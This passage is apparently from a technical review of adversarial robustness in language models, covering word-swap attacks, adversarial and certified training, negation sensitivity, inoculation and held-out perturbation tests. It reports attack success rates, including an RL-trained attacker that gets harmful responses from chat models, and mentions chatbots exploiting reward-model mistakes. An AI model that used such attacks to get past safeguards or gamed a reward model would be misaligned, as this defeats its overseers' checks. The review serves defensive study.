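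A2T replaces at most 10% of the words, and its similarity limits follow Morris and colleagues' advice. Training starts with one epoch on clean text. Before each of the next three epochs, A2T generates adversarial examples against the current model from part of the training set. The model then trains on clean and adversarial examples with equal weight. This is a compromise between using a fixed set of altered copies and Mądry and colleagues' method, which finds new worst cases at every step.

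The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, in per cent, with accuracy on clean text in the last row:

| | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
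| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO, another word-swapping attack | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.0 → 94.5 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 90.3 → 90.2 |

Adversarial training works well against A2T itself and doesn't reduce performance on clean text. Yoo and Qi also conclude that it defends against other attacks, but their results support this only weakly outside IMDB. On short film reviews and SNLI, the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and PWWS fell by at most 5.3 points, and on Yelp TextFooler succeeded slightly more often after training. The 10% limit on replacements may be part of the reason, since it allows only two in a 20-word review. The other attacks also had looser limits and sometimes changed a text's meaning, so some answers counted as failures were correct for the altered text.

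Testing an adversarially trained model on old adversarial examples overstates its robustness. The adversarially trained model correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary model, but a new TextFooler search against the adversarially trained model still succeeded 66% of the time.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version that removes a word and fills the gap with one BERT suggests. It lowered clean accuracy on all four tests, including by 2.4 points on SNLI. They think BERT's suggestions often change the text's meaning, in which case the model was training on wrong labels.

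Random replacement takes even less computation. Hauser and colleagues swapped important words for random neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings during training, without running any attack. On news, five and a half hours of this training cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%. Full adversarial training cut it to 34.5% but took 160 hours. On Yelp, the random method did better, with an attack success rate of 29.8% compared with 59.5% for full adversarial training, although Hauser and colleagues had stopped the full training early to save time.

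They then added a vote, in which the system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the eligible words at random in each, and adds up the classifier's outputs. This cut the success rate of every attack they tried to below 5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most a percentage point. But they built the attacks against the classifier alone. An attacker who could query the whole system with the vote might do better, and they left that test to future work.

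### Guarantees against every listed substitution

Jia and colleagues trained classifiers for certified robustness, meaning a proof that no combination of listed substitutes changes a correct answer. For each word, they drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes. If two substitutes have the vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the other. They calculated the highest and lowest value that each part of the network can take for any point in the boxes. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, the guarantee holds for all 10³¹ versions. Training reduced both the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss. Under attack, the models got 75% of IMDB reviews right, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on random substitutions. On SNLI the figures were 75%,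 41% and 71%.

The guarantee covers only the listed words, not typos or unlisted synonyms, and it doesn't establish that the listed words are synonyms. The boxes also contain points that match no word, such as (0.4, 0.5) in the example, and this extra space grows from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the bounds become too loose to use. The loss in clean accuracy varies. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports little loss with small models, while the 2022 paper reports a drop from 96% to 82% for SAFER, a rival method. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extends the guarantees to texts of any length, but still with small models.

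### Scores under attack in 2026

BERT remains easy to fool when the attacker isn't limited to synonyms. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that can also misspell words. This attacker reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on the two parts of MultiNLI, running the model 13 to 16 times per text.

For models that write answers, Chen and colleagues measured the share of responses to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe under attack. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model they tested, scored 92.6% with one judge and 84.0% with another. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 11.5% and 42.0%. The results include no scores without an attack, so they don't show how much of the unsafe behaviour the altered words caused. An untrained version of the attacker was almost as effective against GPT-5.4-mini, which scored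 84.4% with the second judge.

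## Training when the right answer should change

Training on typos, distractors or paraphrases rewards a model for keeping its answer when the input changes. Some small changes, such as adding "not", require a different answer, and a model trained only to keep its answer may miss them. In 2018 Niu and Bansal tested and trained dialogue models on both kinds of change.

### Seven ways to alter a request for help

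Their main data came from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person conversations from chat channels where users of the Ubuntu operating system get technical help. The model takes in the conversation so far and writes the next reply. Niu and Bansal altered the conversation in seven ways:

| Perturbation | Before | After | Should the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | I don't want you to go | I don't want to you go | No |
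| Drop common words | Ben ate the carrot | Ben ate carrot | No |
| Paraphrase single words and phrases | the display should be set properly | the displaying ought to be set correctly | No |
| Generate a paraphrase of the sentence | sorry i have no idea what that is | i don't have any idea what that's | No |
| Add grammar errors | have decent hardware | have descent hardwares | No |
| Add a negation | suggest you reinstall grub | suggest you don't reinstall grub | Yes |
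| Use an antonym | You need to install Ubuntu | You need to uninstall Ubuntu | Yes |

The generated paraphrases come from a neural network that, unlike Iyyer and colleagues' network, isn't given a target grammatical structure. They are the least reliable of the five harmless changes. Judges gave them 3.26 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. The network's own training pairs, which set the ceiling, scored 3.54 in human checks. One paraphrase turned "download latest compat-wireless and compile" into "download latest and compile", dropping the name of the software.

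The other group also has invalid items. One antonym swap turned "depends on" into "depends off", but most people would read that as a mistake and give the same answer as before.

### Penalising the old reply

Likelihood training raises the probability of a given reply after a given input. It suits the five harmless perturbations because the original reply is still good. Shalyminov and colleagues trained on their disfluent dialogues in the same way.

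The same procedure doesn't work when the altered message adds a negation. It would pair "I don't want some coffee" with "Sure, I will bring you some coffee" and train the model to ignore "don't". The researchers also can't supply the right reply, because the chat logs contain no reply to the altered message. They know only that the old reply should become less likely.

Niu and Bansal therefore added a max-margin penalty. Let s be the original conversation, a the altered one and t the human's reply to the original. The quantity to minimise is

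$$L=\sum_i\Big[-\log P(t_i\mid s_i)+\alpha\max\big(0,\;M+\log P(t_i\mid a_i)-\log P(t_i\mid s_i)\big)\Big]$$

with α set to 1 and the margin M to 0.1. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but minimising that version would make good replies less likely.) The idea comes partly from image description. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015) penalises a model if its description of one object in a picture would fit another object nearly as well.

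Suppose the old reply has a probability of 30% after the original message and 28% after the negated one. The first term of the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.204. The difference between the two log probabilities is 0.069, which is 0.031 short of the 0.1 margin, so the total loss is 1.235. If the probability after the negated message drops to 27%, the difference exceeds the margin and the penalty disappears.

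This requirement is weak because a reply with a probability of 27% may still be the model's most likely one, so a model can satisfy the loss without changing what it writes.

In the appendix, Niu and Bansal report that the penalty had no effect when they started from models they had already trained, because the human replies already met the margin. They therefore replaced t in the penalty with the model's own reply, which keeps changing during training. Meeting the margin also shows that the models were not completely insensitive to negation, since it made the human reply somewhat less likely. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports something similar in newer models, whose probabilities shift consistently when a prompt contains a negation, but often not enough to make the right answer the most likely.

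### Three combinations of training and test

The tests count how many technical verbs, such as "install", and technical nouns, such as "root", a model's reply shares with the human's. These counts give an activity F1 for the verbs and an entity F1 for the nouns. Scores are low because a technical question can have many good replies. The main model, a recurrent network called VHRED, has an activity F1 of 5.94 and an entity F1 of 3.52 on normal input.

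Even after a negation, the scorer uses the human's reply to the original message, so a high score can be a bad sign:

| Training | Test | Harmless perturbation | Negation or antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Perturbed | A drop indicates over-sensitivity | No drop suggests over-stability |
| Perturbed | Perturbed | The score should rise | The score should fall |
| Perturbed | Normal | The score should hold or rise | The score should hold or rise |

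These are VHRED's activity F1 scores. In the last column, judges compared 100 replies to normal input from the trained model and the original one, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Perturbation | Normal training, perturbed test | Perturbed training, perturbed test | Perturbed training, normal test | Judges preferred trained / original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 | 49 / 32 |
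| Dropped words | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 | 45 / 36 |
| Word paraphrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 | 37 / 41 |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 | 41 / 33 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 | 41 / 30 |
| All five | – | – | 6.74 | 49 / 28 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 | 34 / 41 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 | 40 / 31 |

Generated paraphrases did the most damage, lowering the score from 5.94 to 4.25. Training on them raised the score to 5.89, recovering 97% of the loss. Training can't restore a missing software name, so most of the damage probably came from the paraphraser's unfamiliar style rather than lost information. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies, recovered 69%.

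Negations and antonyms barely changed the original model's F1 score, and Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored them. However, the model's replies may have changed even though its F1 didn't, because most replies share so few technical words with the human's that a quite different reply can score the same.

The other measure is the cosine similarity between the average word embeddings of the replies before and after each perturbation. It was 0.69 for negations, 0.66 for antonyms and 0.71 for swapped words. VHRED changed its reply about as much after a harmless swap as after a negation, so it seems to have failed to distinguish the two rather than to have ignored changes to its input.

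The lower scores after training are also hard to interpret, because they show only that the replies became less like the old ones, and a vague reply satisfies the penalty as well as a good one does. For example, when given the advice not to reinstall GRUB, the program that starts the computer's operating system, the trained model wrote "I don't know how to do that" twice in one sentence.

### Better replies to ordinary messages

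Training on perturbed dialogue also improved replies to unaltered messages. Training with all five harmless perturbations together raised activity F1 from 5.94 to 6.74 and entity F1 from 3.52 to 3.97, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's noise training usually lowered scores on clean text. Chat users already drop words and make grammar mistakes, so training on perturbed conversations may have helped prepare the model for the normal test.

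The human comparisons support this less strongly. For the model trained on all five perturbations, a lead at least as large as its 49 to 28 would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the two models were equally good. No model trained on a single perturbation has such a clear lead. Judges slightly preferred the original model to the ones trained on word paraphrases and on negations, although word paraphrases had produced the highest entity F1 of any single perturbation (3.87). Niu and Bansal point out that the judges could assess how natural a reply was but usually not whether its technical advice made sense, though F1 doesn't measure the quality of the advice either.

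Niu and Bansal continued training models that were already finished, so the extra training alone could have affected the results. As a control, they repeated the max-margin training with random conversations in place of the negated or antonym versions, and neither model's performance changed significantly.

This control doesn't cover the likelihood training on the five harmless perturbations, which produced VHRED's clean gains. That would require a comparison with a model trained for the same extra time on unaltered conversations, which is missing. The control still provides indirect evidence. Its loss includes the ordinary likelihood term, so the control models did get extra training on clean conversations, and it didn't help them. I think the perturbations probably account for most of VHRED's gains.

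A follow-up points the same way. In *Automatically Learning Data Augmentation Policies for Dialogue Tasks*, Niu and Bansal (2019) had a second network choose which perturbations to combine, how many words to alter and how often. Its reward was the dialogue model's F1 on held-back conversations. The set of perturbations was slightly different, with stammering added and generated paraphrases left out:

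| Training | Extra passes through the data | Activity F1 | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Every perturbation in turn | One for each | 6.53 | 3.79 |
| Learned mix | One | 7.02 | 4.00 |
| Learned mix, fitted to each input | One | 7.04 | 3.90 |

The learned mixes did better with fewer extra passes, so longer training can't explain their lead. Judges also preferred both to the model trained on every perturbation in turn, by 43 to 30 and 50 to 37. Searching for each mix took three days on six GPUs.

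### Agents that used only the names

Niu and Bansal also tested DynoNet, a model that He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. In its task, two agents cooperate to find a mutual friend. Each has a private list of friends with details such as school and employer, and can either send a message or select a friend from its list. The other agent receives both messages and selections.

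None of the perturbations that worked on the Ubuntu models had any effect on these agents, so Niu and Bansal tried more drastic ones:

| Messages | Pairs that found the friend | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 16.1 |
| Random words | 82% | 22.9 |
| Random words, with names of people, schools and so on kept | 95% | 17.2 |
| Normal words, with misleading names | 77% | 24.1 |

The agents did as well as usual when everything except the names was nonsense, so they evidently made little use of the other words, including any negations. Misleading names hurt their performance more than random words did, so they relied on the names.

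The success rate is a lenient measure, though, because the lists have only 5 to 12 friends and the agents can guess repeatedly. Even pairs that exchange gibberish succeed 82% of the time. In He and colleagues' conversations between people, the words around the names sometimes matter. One player named Emily as the friend who liked embroidery, then apologised and said it was Michelle. An agent that uses only the names can't tell which name was the mistake.

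Niu and Bansal didn't try adversarial training here. When the input is random words, the old message would already be so unlikely that the penalty would be zero. With misleading names, an agent's own list doesn't show which names are false, so training would also push the agent to ignore true information.

### Grammar errors and subwords

Changing the model's input units can sometimes replace adversarial training. Niu and Bansal built a version of VHRED that uses subwords, splitting "cakes" into "cake" and "s". If a grammar error removes the "s", the input still contains "cake".

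| Model | Normal input | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 5.94 | 5.60 |
| Whole words, trained on grammar errors | 6.05 | 5.93 |
| Subwords | 5.99 | 5.86 |

Without training on perturbed text, the subword model lost 0.13 points of activity F1, which is not a significant drop. It also needed only about a quarter of the vocabulary. The advantage is probably limited to errors that don't change a word's stem, since misspellings badly hurt Belinkov and Bisk's subword system.

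### Practising both kinds of change

Practice with harmless changes alone can make a model worse at noticing the important ones. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, attacked entailment classifiers with synonyms, which should leave the answer alone, and with single antonyms, which should change it. An antonym attack succeeds if the classifier keeps its old answer. Success rates on MultiNLI were, in per cent:

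| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| | A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| | Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | A2T | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| | Balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made both models much more resistant to synonyms but more likely to miss an antonym. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general risk of adversarial training, but training with A2T, Yoo and Qi's faster attack, barely changed the antonym figures. One possible reason is that SAFER took its synonyms from ordinary word embeddings, which often place opposites close together. Some of the "synonyms" may therefore have been antonyms, in which case the training directly rewarded the models for ignoring them.

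The balanced method trains on both kinds of swap. Let d be the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x the original, x₊ a version with synonyms and x₋ a version with an antonym. The added penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\;m+d(x,x_+)-d(x,x_-)\big)$$

The loss falls as the antonym version moves further from the original than the synonym version does. The tradeoff is weaker protection against synonyms than SAFER gives.

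Vague replies remained a problem in dialogue. To discourage them, Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, reward a reply according to how much less likely it becomes when they scramble, delete or replace parts of the conversation. "I don't know" is about equally likely either way, so it gets almost no reward. They also penalise the model when the difference in likelihood falls below a margin. On a five-point scale, judges' ratings rose from 2.69 to 3.05 for consistency with the conversation and from 3.05 to 3.34 for diversity. Harmless rewording did hardly any more damage than before, so the model had mostly become more sensitive to changes that should affect its reply.

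### Negation in current models

Recent models still overlook changes that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) replaced words such as "max" and "min" with their opposites in 50 programming problems, then ran six models' solutions on the original tests. 46% of the solutions still passed, probably because the models had overlooked the change. When a neutral name replaced the descriptive function name, 34% passed. Some of the 46% may be defensible, because a programmer who saw that the function name contradicted the description might also suspect a typo.

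Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on 48% of the questions it had answered correctly without the negation, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 60%. The more confident an open model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated.

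A fixed margin takes no account of that confidence, so Yoon and colleagues made the margin grow with it. Their method, ALiT, works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It exaggerates the change that the negation already causes:

$$\text{target}=z(x)+\beta\,[z(x_{\text{neg}})-z(x)]$$

where z gives the logits for the original question x and its negated version. Suppose the negation lowers "Madrid" from 10 to 8 and raises "Paris" from 6 to 7 (invented numbers). Madrid still wins. Doubling both changes gives 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris, and the model trains towards those targets. ALiT picks the smallest β that puts an alternative far enough ahead, and the required lead is proportional to the original gap between the top two answers.

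They trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions and tested it on five others. The table gives percentages, and variety is lower when a model keeps falling back on the same answer:

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Lower the old answer's probability | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |
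| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |

Training the model only to make the old answer less likely has the same weakness as Niu and Bansal's penalty. The model stops answering "Madrid" but often doesn't name a city at all. Fine-tuning on chosen alternatives keeps the answers sensible, but the model learns a few stock replies. When the stock reply was the answer to avoid, fine-tuning cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

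ALiT avoids both problems on these figures, but its exact gain is less certain. The paper also splits the questions by whether the stock reply was the one to avoid, and reports 67.1% and 40.2% for ALiT on the two groups. Both scores are below 85.0%, so they cannot average to it, however the groups are weighted.

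## Testing on perturbations left out of training

A model that does well on the perturbation used in training may have learned the task or only the perturbation, as BiDAF's scores on AddSent and AddSentMod showed. Researchers have tried to tell which by watching how a model adapts to a few perturbed examples and by testing it on perturbations left out of its training.

### Inoculation with a small dose

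Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start with a model trained on ordinary data and a challenge set, a collection of perturbed examples on which the model does badly. They continue training the model on a small number of these examples, up to 1,000, and stop when its score on held-back clean data has not improved for five epochs. Then they test it on both clean and perturbed text. They distinguish three outcomes:

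- **The gap closes and the clean score holds.** The original training data lacked examples of this kind, and the model can handle them after a little practice.
- **Neither score changes.** The model itself has a weakness that more data of this kind doesn't fix.
- **The clean score falls.** The challenge set conflicts with the original data, for example because it has a different mix of right answers or contains a giveaway.

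The gap is the loss from the perturbation, so the share that closes is the share of loss recovered.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built five of the six challenge sets for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. Each item is a pair of sentences whose relation is entailment, contradiction or neither ("neutral"). Some tests add a phrase that is always true and so can't change the relation. The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, consists of Jia and Liang's distractors.

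| Challenge set | Perturbation | Effect of inoculation | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Hardly any | Holds |
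| Spelling | A misspelled word in the second sentence | Hardly any | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities, such as "350 pounds" and "less than 750 pounds" | 100 examples close the whole gap | Falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distractor at the end of the paragraph | 400 examples close over 60% of the gap | Falls |

The first five results are for ESIM, a neural model for inference. A second inference model followed the same pattern but needed 750 examples for numerical reasoning. The last row is for BiDAF, whose score on clean data fell by 7%.

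For word overlap and negation, 100 examples amount to less than 0.03% of the original training data. A weakness that disappears with so few examples probably came from the data. The length test is weak evidence about ESIM either way, because the added words initially lowered its accuracy by only about 2.5%.

The spelling result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute it to a weakness in ESIM that goes beyond how it represents words, because a version that also processed individual letters did no better. But 1,000 sentences with about one typo each cover only a tiny fraction of possible misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, which recovered most of its loss on keyboard typos, had a complete noisy training set. The second outcome may therefore mean only that ESIM was trained on too few misspelled examples.

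### What a closed gap can hide

ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which involves comparing numbers, give the right answer for 82% of the numerical test:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the second sentence contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
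3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

Naik and colleagues write that their program put the phrase in the second sentence of entailment pairs and in the first sentence of neutral pairs, the reverse of what those labels require. Either the published rules mix up the two sentences or the data does. If the data does, many labels are wrong and a model would have to give wrong answers to score well, which would also explain the fall in its clean score. An error in the published rules seems more likely, because the study's annotators agreed with 91% of the labels they checked.

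Inoculation is uninformative when every example in a challenge set has the same right answer. Every pair in Naik and colleagues' antonym test is a contradiction, so a model can get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction". Liu and colleagues left the test out for this reason. Their published scores are slightly inflated, because for each number of fine-tuning examples they report the score from the learning rate that did best on the challenge set.

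A more serious limit is that the same program produces the training and test examples. Naik and colleagues had already shown the problem by training a recurrent network on the original pairs plus a copy of each with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, recovering 93% of the loss, and its clean accuracy stayed at 70.2%. On pairs with "green is not red" added instead, it scored 49.0%. Liu and colleagues' scheme would count this network as a clear case of the first outcome, although it had learned little more than to ignore one phrase.

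In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) varied one property of the examples at a time. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs such as "There are 3 apples on the table" and "There are more than 2 apples on the table". After about 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned to compare numbers. But when they trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 examples. They suspect it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. Current models are much better at arithmetic than BERT, but testing them on number ranges left out of training is just as useful.

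The same method gave a more encouraging result for grammar. BERT had to recognise that "lend Italy some of their land" implies "lend some of their land to Italy". After fine-tuning, it did nearly as well with verbs not in the training examples, but training on short, simple sentences left it weaker on long, complex ones. Training data for this problem should therefore prioritise varied sentence structure over varied verbs.

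### Picking the most useful examples

Liu and colleagues suspected that BiDAF had relied on the distractor always being at the end of the paragraph. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph. They also chose the inoculation examples differently. They trained a small question-answering model on the challenge set for five epochs and calculated how much its F1 score on each example varied. Then they inoculated the original model with the 500 examples whose scores varied most, on the theory that a model learns most from cases it sometimes gets right.

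The table compares this with random examples and with examples that all contain a distractor. TriviaQA is a separate collection of trivia questions, and all scores are F1:

| Inoculation | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled sentences | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
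| 500 most variable | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The new selection method closes 81% of the gap on Adversarial SQuAD, compared with 67% for random examples. But shuffling the sentences cuts its gain from 12.4 points to 7.0, so position still accounts for a good part of what the model learned. Chen and Tanrikulu write that their method lowers scores on the other tests less than random selection does, but their figures show slightly larger drops on both SQuAD and TriviaQA.

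The reported gains may be too high. The paper reports results on the full challenge set of 1,787 examples and mentions no separate test portion, so the test apparently included the examples used for inoculation. The shuffled version contains the same questions and answers, which makes it a weak check on memorisation.

### Holding out a whole family

A stricter test excludes from training every perturbation that works in a particular way. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) describes the basic design, in which researchers fine-tune a separate model on each challenge set and test it on all the others. It also trains single models on several sets, one after another or mixed together, because keeping a separate model for each perturbation soon becomes impractical.

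Two studies from 2026 add useful comparisons. Together they suggest the following procedure:

1. Before training, sort the perturbations into families by what they change, such as letters, character codes or whole sentences.
2. Train on some of them. Hold out some members of the training families and at least one entire family.
3. Train a control model on the same number of extra examples without perturbations, to separate the effect of the perturbations from that of more training.
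4. Train another model on every family, to see how much room for improvement there was.
5. Test all the models on clean text and on each perturbation separately. If a perturbation involves a search for harmful edits, run a new search against each model.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, carried out much of this with a BERT spam filter. They trained one version on spam with inserted letters or invisible characters and another on all nine kinds of perturbation in the study. The table gives the percentage of perturbed spam that each version caught, for five of the perturbations left out of the first version's training:

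| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all | Remaining gap | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted in a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 92% |
| Text reordered by hidden codes | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 | 66% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 | 66% |

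Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter, look the same to people as the letters they replace, but computers store them under different codes. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a family of perturbations, where the gap is at most 2.3 points, but much less to perturbations that change the character codes.

The remaining gap exaggerates the contrast between look-alike characters and visible edits, because the ordinary filter already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible edits and had little room to improve. With look-alike characters, training on the two other kinds raised the catch rate by 38.4 points out of a possible 58.2, or 66% of the possible gain. That share is the same as for reordered text and larger than for inserted spaces, which belong to the same family as inserted letters. The training clearly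 carried over to look-alike characters, although the filter still missed a fifth of the spam altered this way, which is a serious weakness.

The boundary between families of perturbations is also debatable. Salman and colleagues suggest closing the gap by adding a perturbation of the character codes to the training data, but they had already included invisible characters, which arguably belong to the same family. They also tested the trained filters on messages altered beforehand, without searching for new edits that would fool each filter. In the experiments with A2T, a model appeared much more robust when tested on old adversarial examples than when tested with a new search.

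Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, used the control described in the third step. Their model picks one of several named options, and the attacks either add sentences that push it towards a wrong option or disturb the text in other ways. They trained the model on 761 extra examples from four families of attack. Compared with the control, this training cut the success rate of held-out sentence attacks from 33% to 3%.

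Character noise remained largely unsolved. In the paper's summary, the rate for held-out character edits falls from 25% to 20%, but this figure also includes attacks that add many irrelevant sentences. The rate for character edits alone fell by only 3.0 points, from 34.7%. A model given extra training only on character noise improved by 5.8 points on the kinds of noise it had trained on. The study used synthetic examples, one base model and a single training run for each method, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between character edits and sentence attacks is too large to dismiss.

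Both studies found that training carries over between perturbations that work in similar ways. Their results differ for character changes, where the spam filter improved a great deal and Khan and P's model hardly improved. The number of examples may be part of the reason, since the spam filter trained on altered versions of roughly 2,100 messages. Spam also usually has other signs, such as a suspicious offer, that survive a few changed letters. Liu and colleagues' training on a small number of examples also failed to help with spelling changes, but it did help with added phrases. A model may need only a few examples to learn to disregard a certain kind of sentence, but words can be garbled in far more ways. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

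### From edited words to inserted sentences

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker sorts them, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers during its training. Scores make failure easy to define. A model fails if it scores an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or if adding an irrelevant sentence raises a passage's score.

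These are the results for rerankers. The columns for edits give the average number of steps an attacker needed, with failed attacks counted as 512, so higher is better. The next column gives the percentage of irrelevant sentences that raised a passage's score, and the last one measures ranking quality on clean text:

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentences | Clean quality |
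|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Perturbed vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training the reranker on one kind of edit helps protect it against the others. Training on simple edits, such as swapped letters and deleted words, protects it slightly better against the language model's swaps than training on HotFlip does. Neither protects it against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminates that weakness but makes the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits.

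The pattern was different for reward models. Training them on inserted text raised the number of simple edits an attacker needed from 98 to 163, and the number of HotFlip swaps from 94 to 142. Whether robustness to one perturbation extends to another therefore depends on the model as well as the perturbation. The reward models and rerankers were built on different language models, so the difference in task may not explain the difference in results.

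Training on all four kinds together worked best overall for rerankers and slightly improved their performance on clean examples. Inoculation sometimes lowered the clean score. One likely reason for the difference is that Tamber and colleagues kept training on clean examples alongside the perturbed ones, while Liu and colleagues' later training used only the challenge set. But an attacker allowed 512 steps still succeeded against the reranker trained on all four between 81% and 95% of the time, depending on the kind of edit. Tamber and colleagues chose this generous limit because a stricter one can make a model look more robust than it is.

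They also tested their reward models against an adversary that none of the training had imitated, a chatbot trained to get high scores from the reward model. Such a chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better answers. A judge model compared an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the robust reward model to one trained with the ordinary reward model. It preferred the first in 46.1% of comparisons and the second in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a looser limit on how far training could change the chatbot, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The advantage is small but statistically significant, and it is better evidence of general robustness than another test with random typos would be.

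### Imitating attacks that people wrote

Human attackers rewrite text freely, without keeping to one family of perturbations, and learn from earlier successes. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote in three rounds to fool successive models. The researchers trained BERT on the first round, added artificial attacks to its training data, and tested it on the later rounds.

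To make the artificial attacks, they trained a language model, T5, to write second sentences like those in the first round. In one version, a small classifier also steered each word so that the sentence would fit its intended label. The results often recombine phrases from existing attacks. For example, a sentence about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort became "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." Accuracies are in per cent:

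| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
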